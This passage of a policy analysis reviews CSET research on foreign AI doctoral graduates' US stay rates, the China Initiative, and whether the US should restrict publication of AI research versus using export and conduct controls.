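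*Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) examined what new graduates planned to do. Corrigan and colleagues then used a National Science Foundation survey to find out where graduates actually lived. Another CSET paper, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (Zwetsloot, Arnold and others, 2019), had already covered AI specifically. In 2025, the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics published a table, *Residence of 2017–19 U.S. S&E doctorate recipients on temporary visas*, and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, checked where 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin now work.

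| Source | Group | Date or interval | Still in the US: Chinese | Still in the US: all foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019 | AI doctorates | Five years after graduation | 91% | Over 80% |
| Corrigan and colleagues | STEM doctorates, 2000–2015 | February 2017 | 90% | 77% |
| NCSES | Science and engineering doctorates, 2017–19 | 2023 | 83% | 73% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 100 top AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 2025 | 87% | Not covered |

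The drop from 90 to 83 percent overstates the change, because Corrigan and colleagues' 90 percent is an average over sixteen years of graduates, some of whom had only just finished. Among Chinese nationals who graduated in 2012 and 2013, and so had been out about as long as the newer group, 86 percent were still in the United States. A three-point fall between surveys that define their groups differently is weak evidence of a trend.

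However, stay rates measured after five years may overstate how many graduates stay for their whole careers. Shvadron and colleagues found that about a quarter of all actively publishing graduates, including Americans, had left within fifteen years, as had between 20 and 30 percent of those in AI. The share who left is about half the share who were foreign. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, then close to half of the foreign scientists who kept publishing eventually left, compared with 27 percent in Corrigan and colleagues' oldest group. Part of the difference arises because people who join American companies and stop publishing are no longer counted in Shvadron and colleagues' sample. Shvadron and colleagues give no separate rate for Chinese graduates.

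The high rates in the table do not describe the many AI engineers who have no doctorate. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, finds that about three-quarters of foreign doctoral graduates stay long-term, but only half of those with master's degrees and fewer than a fifth of those with bachelor's degrees.

Foreign graduates decide whether to stay in the United States based on jobs, immigration rules and family ties, according to the research that Corrigan and colleagues review. More of them left after the dot-com crash and the 2008 recession, and fewer left as the economy recovered. Most Chinese graduates who leave do so right after finishing their degree. Those who want to settle face a long wait, because no country's citizens may receive more than 7 percent of the green cards issued in a year. By one projection, a Chinese citizen who applied in 2020 would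 wait more than a decade.

The five-year stay rate for the graduates of 2025 and 2026 can't be measured yet. The latest data on graduates' plans are from 2024, when 75.8 percent of all doctoral graduates on temporary visas intended to stay, up from 72 percent in 2018 (NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*). American visa rules have tightened since then. In the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026), Denis Simon cites Stanford research finding that departures of established China-born scientists rose by about 75 percent after 2018, with two-thirds of them going to China. This increase is compatible with a high stay rate, because a small annual outflow could nearly double and still be small.

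### A visa ban in numbers

If 1,000 Chinese nationals earn American doctorates in AI-related subjects, then at the NCSES rate of 83 percent, 830 will be living in the United States about five years later and 170 elsewhere. Under a blanket visa ban, the country would have lost those 830 scientists, minus any replacements universities could find, and the research all 1,000 did as students.

In return, the ban would have stopped 170 people from taking American training abroad. Some of them would not have gone to China, and many would have trained in Britain, Singapore or Beijing instead, so the ban would have kept from China only what they could not have learned elsewhere. It would also have stopped the 830 from sending any knowledge to China while working in America.

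If only the leavers transfer knowledge, the ban benefits the United States on balance when the average leaver harms the country more than about five times as much as the average stayer helps it (830 stayers divided by 170 leavers is 4.9). At the older stay rate of 90 percent, the harm would have to be more than nine times as large. Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge these graduates transfer that China would otherwise lack. The average may also mislead, since one engineer from a leading laboratory could matter more than a hundred ordinary graduates. That possibility supports screening for particular jobs and projects rather than a ban, which would exclude hundreds of people to stop a few.

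### Keeping students, with conditions

Although Hannas and Chang are alarmed about transfer, they want more Chinese AI students to settle in America. In 2019 they proposed a clear path from student visa to citizenship, possibly with visa and green card categories reserved for computing talent. They also proposed lifting the numerical limits and country caps that delay AI workers, and creating a visa route for foreign founders of AI companies. At the same time, they recommended reviewing consular interviews and Mantis, the interagency screening program for visa applicants, so that both would focus on the people and practices of greatest concern.

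Permanent residence makes a scientist less dependent on finding work in China, but the scientist could still enter a "two bases" agreement. The disclosure rules for federal grant holders that Hannas and Chang proposed in 2023 would help, as long as they cover second posts.

Puglisi (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, is more guarded. Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia then at CSET, told senators that Chinese visitors must hand over information if their government asks, whatever their own views. China's 2017 intelligence law requires all citizens to assist intelligence work. Puglisi opposes both shutting out foreign scientists and ignoring the problem, with equal firmness. Puglisi calls for universities and laboratories to report Chinese state funding and talent contracts, and for Chinese access to American facilities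 to depend on China sharing data in return.

The law establishes a power to compel, but Puglisi gives no evidence of how often Chinese officials use it on students in America. Puglisi also overstates a CSET finding by testifying that half of some 200 associations advertise their support for China only in Chinese. The nearest figure in Fedasiuk and Weinstein is 26 of the 52 groups whose English pages did not mention technology transfer, about an eighth of their sample.

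Puglisi's strongest point is that the United States may underestimate the threat from insiders because it isn't looking for it. American counterintelligence concentrates on foreign intelligence officers, military technology and crimes, while China also relies on students, scientists and business people who may break no law. If so, the low number of convictions would be a poor measure of how much transfer occurs. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year, which suggests that even a rich company can be slow to notice. Corrigan, whose own data show that few doctoral graduates leave, also told Axios in *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022) that research security remains a concern. But a lack of evidence doesn't support the claim of a large hidden threat either. Disclosure rules and audits at the most sensitive laboratories would produce some evidence and do far less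 harm than excluding a nationality.

### The China Initiative

Critics say that research on Chinese transfer casts suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to February 2022, gives them grounds for saying so. *MIT Technology Review*, which Simon cites in the Quincy Institute brief, counted at least 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88 percent of them of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. About a third of the cases had led to convictions by 2021, when some were still open. In a survey that Simon also cites, 42 percent of American scientists of Chinese descent felt that the government had racially profiled them.

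If the initiative helped drive scientists to China, it may have caused some of the transfer it was meant to prevent. The timing is consistent with this, but the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities may also have encouraged people to leave in those years. In a June 2021 *Lawfare* article that CSET lists, CSET's Emily Weinstein and Ainikki Riikonen called the initiative counterproductive for American innovation.

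CSET's analysts control how they present their work, though not how prosecutors use it. An estimate of 145,000 members of "technology-transferring" associations is easy to misuse, even with a warning that it doesn't show who transferred anything. In testimony, Puglisi says plainly that there is no room for ethnic profiling and that China's methods harm the innocent majority of ethnic Chinese. Puglisi adds that Beijing portrays changes in American policy as ethnic profiling to divert attention from its own conduct. That may well be true, but the record of the China Initiative shows that scientists had their own grounds for complaint.

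Simon argues that broad restrictions would damage the American research system more than the Chinese one. American laboratories depend on foreign graduate students, while China would respond to exclusion by building up its own universities, where Americans could not see the work. Simon instead proposes "smart openness", which would keep education and basic research open, control defined sensitive areas, screen by project instead of nationality, and give universities federal money for security offices.

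There is good evidence, including the stay rates, that the United States depends on foreign talent. The comparison of damage has weaker support. The Quincy Institute brief lists fifteen benefits of exchange with China but, like the visa example, doesn't estimate what the United States loses through it. Simon's remedies are close to those of Hannas and Chang and of Puglisi, who also want disclosure and closer attention to sensitive work. They differ mainly over how much undetected transfer to assume, and better disclosure would help to settle that.

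## Whether to restrict publication: the argument and CSET's advice

Unlike disclosure rules and closer screening, which apply to people, a limit on publication would apply to research that anyone can read. American law has mostly not restricted such research for forty years.

### What American law covers now

President Reagan set the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under it, federal agencies that fund such research should leave the results unrestricted as far as possible and classify the work if national security requires secrecy.

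The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, take a similar approach. They exempt most technology and software that the owner has "published", meaning made available to the public with no limits on passing it on. They also exempt fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A company that keeps a training method to itself can claim neither exemption. The department can narrow the exemptions, as it has for files posted online that let a machine make a gun.

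In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added the weights of certain advanced AI models to its control list. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

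The rule that removed the entry now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop anyone from getting round the existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Openly published AI papers, code and weights remain exempt.

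That could change for weights. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Uren expected the American government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations but would not stop an American from publishing anything.

The government came closest to controlling a model itself on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

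The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers two of this order's claims novel: that a model is itself a controlled item, and that giving someone access to it is an export. A customer who types questions into a model never receives its weights, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog cites recent regulations as a reason to doubt that such access "releases" any technology. Although the order concerned a commercial service rather than a publication, it shows how quickly the department can restrict AI by letter, without public rulemaking.

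### The case for publication controls

An argument for restricting publication needs four premises:

1. China gains from open American AI research.
2. A restriction would deny China that gain.
3. The gain denied to China would be worth more than the cost to American research and recruitment.
4. The government could enforce the restriction.

CSET's research gives good support for the premise that China gains, but it also gives reasons to doubt the other three premises, at least for a broad rule.

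Chinese institutes pay a large staff to read foreign papers, and Hannas and Chang judge that China tries harder than other countries to cut the cost and risk of innovation by using foreign research. How much China gains is unknown. Americans gain from the same openness. In the CSET brief *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) explains that companies give away software that was expensive to write because outside developers improve it for free, new employees arrive already knowing how to use it, and the company can sell related products.

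### What China would lose

A restriction would deny China only what Chinese researchers could not find elsewhere or work out for themselves. China now produces more than a third of the world's AI papers, and Graylin and Rosenwasser place its leading models at or near the frontier. Its researchers would therefore probably rediscover many withheld results before long. For those results, a restriction would only delay China, which might matter for a military application but would matter much less for a general method.

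Flynn doubted that export controls could even delay the spread of general-purpose AI software, such as machine-learning frameworks. Most of it was already public, and its owners wanted as many people as possible to use it. Even companies that sell expensive software often fail to prevent copying, and companies that give software away have no reason to try. Flynn reached the same conclusion about untrained algorithms and about datasets with no military use.

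The brief instead recommends controls on the machines that make AI chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 94 percent of the world market for these machines. One firm made the most advanced photolithography machines, producing a few dozen a year and selling them for $116 million each. Unlike research papers, chipmaking machines come from few suppliers, are hard for buyers to copy, and are large and rare enough for officials to track.

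Flynn opposed wider controls on the chips themselves until chipmaking equipment was under control, because a ban on chips alone would push China to make its own. The brief's example is the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, Chinese engineers used a domestic design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. The example is weaker than it looks, because Flynn dates the controls to 2016 and TaihuLight was already the world's fastest supercomputer in June of that year. A processor takes years to design, so Chinese engineers had probably started well before the controls.

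Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls since 2022 may also have backfired by hastening China's shift to cheap, open models. As evidence, they cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and Chinese developers might have chosen cheap, open models even without the controls.

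In 2020, when a trained AI system could usually do only one narrow task, Flynn separated general-purpose tools, which spread freely, from trained systems for specific uses, which their makers had reason to protect. That division no longer fits large language models, which are both trained and general-purpose. Flynn's reasoning about incentives is still useful. The owner of a closed model earns money by selling access and will guard the weights, so an export control on them requires what the company already wants to do. A developer that releases weights wants them to spread. The January 2025 rule made much the same distinction between closed and released weights.

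### What it would cost

In June 2019, Toner told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that open AI research was valuable to the United States and that poorly targeted restrictions would do harm. Flynn's brief gives several reasons why. An export rule would slow sharing at home, because American researchers share work with one another mainly on the open internet, where foreigners can read it too. Flynn compares this to making Americans mail encyclopedias to one another while everyone else used Wikipedia. Small companies would find it hardest to comply, and a rule about what Americans may discuss with foreign colleagues would make American laboratories less attractive to both American and foreign researchers.

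The rule would also apply inside American laboratories, because the regulations count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Many foreign-born engineers would be unaffected because they are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules treat as Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore go too far when they conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers out of their own models, based on their estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. But a laboratory would still have to separate its remaining foreign staff from its best work, and most foreign doctoral graduates in AI have stayed in the United States.

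Flynn also expected restrictions to alienate researchers. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, held back a trained model for fear of misuse, and many researchers protested, even though it had released the software and much of the data. That episode is weaker evidence today, because leading companies no longer release their best models and still find enough people who want to work for them.

Nobody has measured how much restricting publication would hold China back or how much it would harm American research. The harm is easier to predict, because it follows from how American researchers work. The effect on China depends on how much it needs American papers, and that need is probably shrinking.

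### Whether the government could enforce it

A rule restricting publication has to act before release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, and that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of papers. Officials would therefore have to review research before publication, which raises the constitutional problem of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs.

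The encryption disputes of the 1990s did not clearly settle that the government can control intangible code, although Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that they did. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that licensing rules for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before any final decision. A licensing rule for papers written in plain English would be harder to defend than one for code.

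Reviewers would also need a standard for deciding what to restrict. Hoefer describes two that a government could apply to AI models, and either would work for papers. Under an incremental test, officials ask whether a release would add to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability test, they restrict anything with a sensitive use, even if the same capability is available elsewhere. The incremental test would keep restrictions rare, but it requires current knowledge of AI research worldwide, which Hoefer doubts the agencies have. The capability test is easier to apply but would cover far more work, and officials without enough expertise would probably come to rely on it.

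The government could probably enforce a narrow rule for a few companies with the most advanced models, since it knows who they are and already tests some of their systems. It would have little chance of enforcing a rule that covered every university department and independent programmer who might post a useful idea.

### What CSET's authors recommend instead

In 2019 Hannas and Chang did not propose restricting publication. Besides immigration reform and the data-gathering task force, they recommended that experts from government, industry and universities agree on standards for judging transfers. The standards would cover the immediate effect on the American economy and security, the longer-term effect on trading partners, and the effect on global development, including the harm that a failure to cooperate might do. They did not propose a list of banned technologies, although they noted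 that standards could lead to one.

They also wanted the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to coordinate a public campaign warning companies, universities, foreign students and overseas associations about the risks and penalties of some transfers. American companies would have to think further ahead and admit thefts more readily. A warning to foreign students as a group could easily sound like an accusation, and the China Initiative later showed how much harm that could do.

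The last recommendation was to expand American science by improving teaching about AI in schools and offering scholarships and cheap loans to Americans and to students from other liberal democracies. Hannas and Chang wrote that America's open research environment benefits both the country and the world, and that these benefits should be "cherished and encouraged". They doubted that any mix of persuasion and penalties would make China give up its transfer practices. If they are right, Washington can change the size and quality of American research more easily than it can change Chinese behaviour.

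The 2021 book's conclusion is harsher about China but gives no more support to secrecy. Hannas and Tatlow believe that openness makes democracies inventive. If they are right, a democracy that restricts its own publications gives up part of its advantage to reduce China's.

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, proposed a different approach in a 2023 article for CSET. Debates about export controls usually concern lists of products or foreign organisations, but Weinstein and Wolf drew attention to "catch-all" controls, which apply to how an item is used. Exporters need a licence for any American technology covered by the regulations if they know it will help to develop missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, and exporters who avoid finding out are not protected. The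 department can also tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, a power much like the one it used against Anthropic in 2026.

Separate rules on conduct bar "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States) from supporting such weapons programs anywhere, even with published research or open-source software. An American may post a paper on protein design, for example, but may not help a foreign laboratory use it to make a biological weapon. Weinstein and Wolf argue that this avoids the prior-restraint problem because the government controls what people do, not what they may publish. In December 2022 Congress allowed the department to extend these conduct rules to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

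This is the most useful alternative to publication controls that CSET has published. It targets the expert help that papers leave out, and it needs no technical definition of dangerous AI. But it would not stop a Chinese military engineer from reading a paper without that help. Weinstein and Wolf acknowledge that the rules also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology, or work on AI by people who have no reason to suspect it will be used for weapons.

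### Trade secrets and distillation

CSET's more recent testimony has dealt largely with what companies keep secret. Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 on trade secrets in AI, and to the Senate in April 2026 on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A Chinese company can distil an American model through ordinary paid access, without seeing its weights or any paper about it. According to CSET, Toner told the senators there was strong evidence that some Chinese companies were doing this to advance their own research. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave a similar warning in September 2026 and called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

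Toner recommended measures such as sharing intelligence about attacks and helping companies spot misuse of their models, which would also help against other threats. None of these measures requires limits on publication. If Chinese companies go to the trouble of distilling closed models, published papers probably don't give them everything they want, and a rule about papers would not cover some of the transfer that now matters most.

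Hannas and Chang published CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* in November 2026, after unproven allegations that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. They warned that underreacting to China could expose sensitive capabilities, while overreacting could "weaken the ecosystem that the policies are meant to defend". They argued that an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence of stolen technology or of failed export controls, and that espionage, smuggling and illicit transfer each need their own evidence and remedies. By the same reasoning, a theft like Linwei Ding's does not justify restricting the publication of papers.

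### If the leading laboratories are already secretive

Supporters of tighter controls can reply that the openness CSET researchers defended in 2019 and 2020 has already weakened. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. If the companies with the most advanced models keep their best methods secret and still thrive, secrecy can't be as harmful as Flynn feared. A few frontier results might also help a rival enough to be worth guarding. Hoefer gives a good reason to act early. A government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls are important to preserving America's technological and security advantages, and a supporter could extend that view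 to a handful of papers.

The reply is right that some secrecy is tolerable. But a company that keeps a method secret gains an advantage over its competitors, which partly makes up for the loss of outside ideas, while a university researcher under a government ban would lose those ideas and gain nothing. The more the companies withhold, the less a publication rule would add, and the more of its burden would fall on universities and small developers. The rule would matter most where a leading company wanted to publish something dangerous, perhaps to attract staff or win prestige.

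CSET's researchers accept part of this position. Flynn supported controls on militarily sensitive data and on software for specific military or surveillance uses, and thought existing rules already covered them. Toner wants companies to get help protecting their models. Hannas and Chang consider the exposure of sensitive capabilities a real danger.

They disagree more about where to put the effort. Flynn would control equipment, Weinstein and Wolf would control conduct, and Hannas and Chang want the government to learn much more about transfers before it decides. Daniels and Dohmen want more American support for open models. Toner adds that secrecy can make AI harder to govern, a concern the others mostly leave aside. A company that hides its methods from China also hides them from outside researchers who could find dangerous flaws. Toner told Senator Josh Hawley that it was important for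 American AI to stay ahead of China's, but that a lead gained "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet" would not benefit the country.

CSET has published much less about the hardest case, a frontier result that a company wants to publish and that would help China's military. The company could voluntarily delay publication, share the result only with other trusted laboratories, or submit it to a government reviewer. Each choice depends on whether Chinese researchers already have the result, and the analysis centre that Hannas and Chang propose could help find that out.
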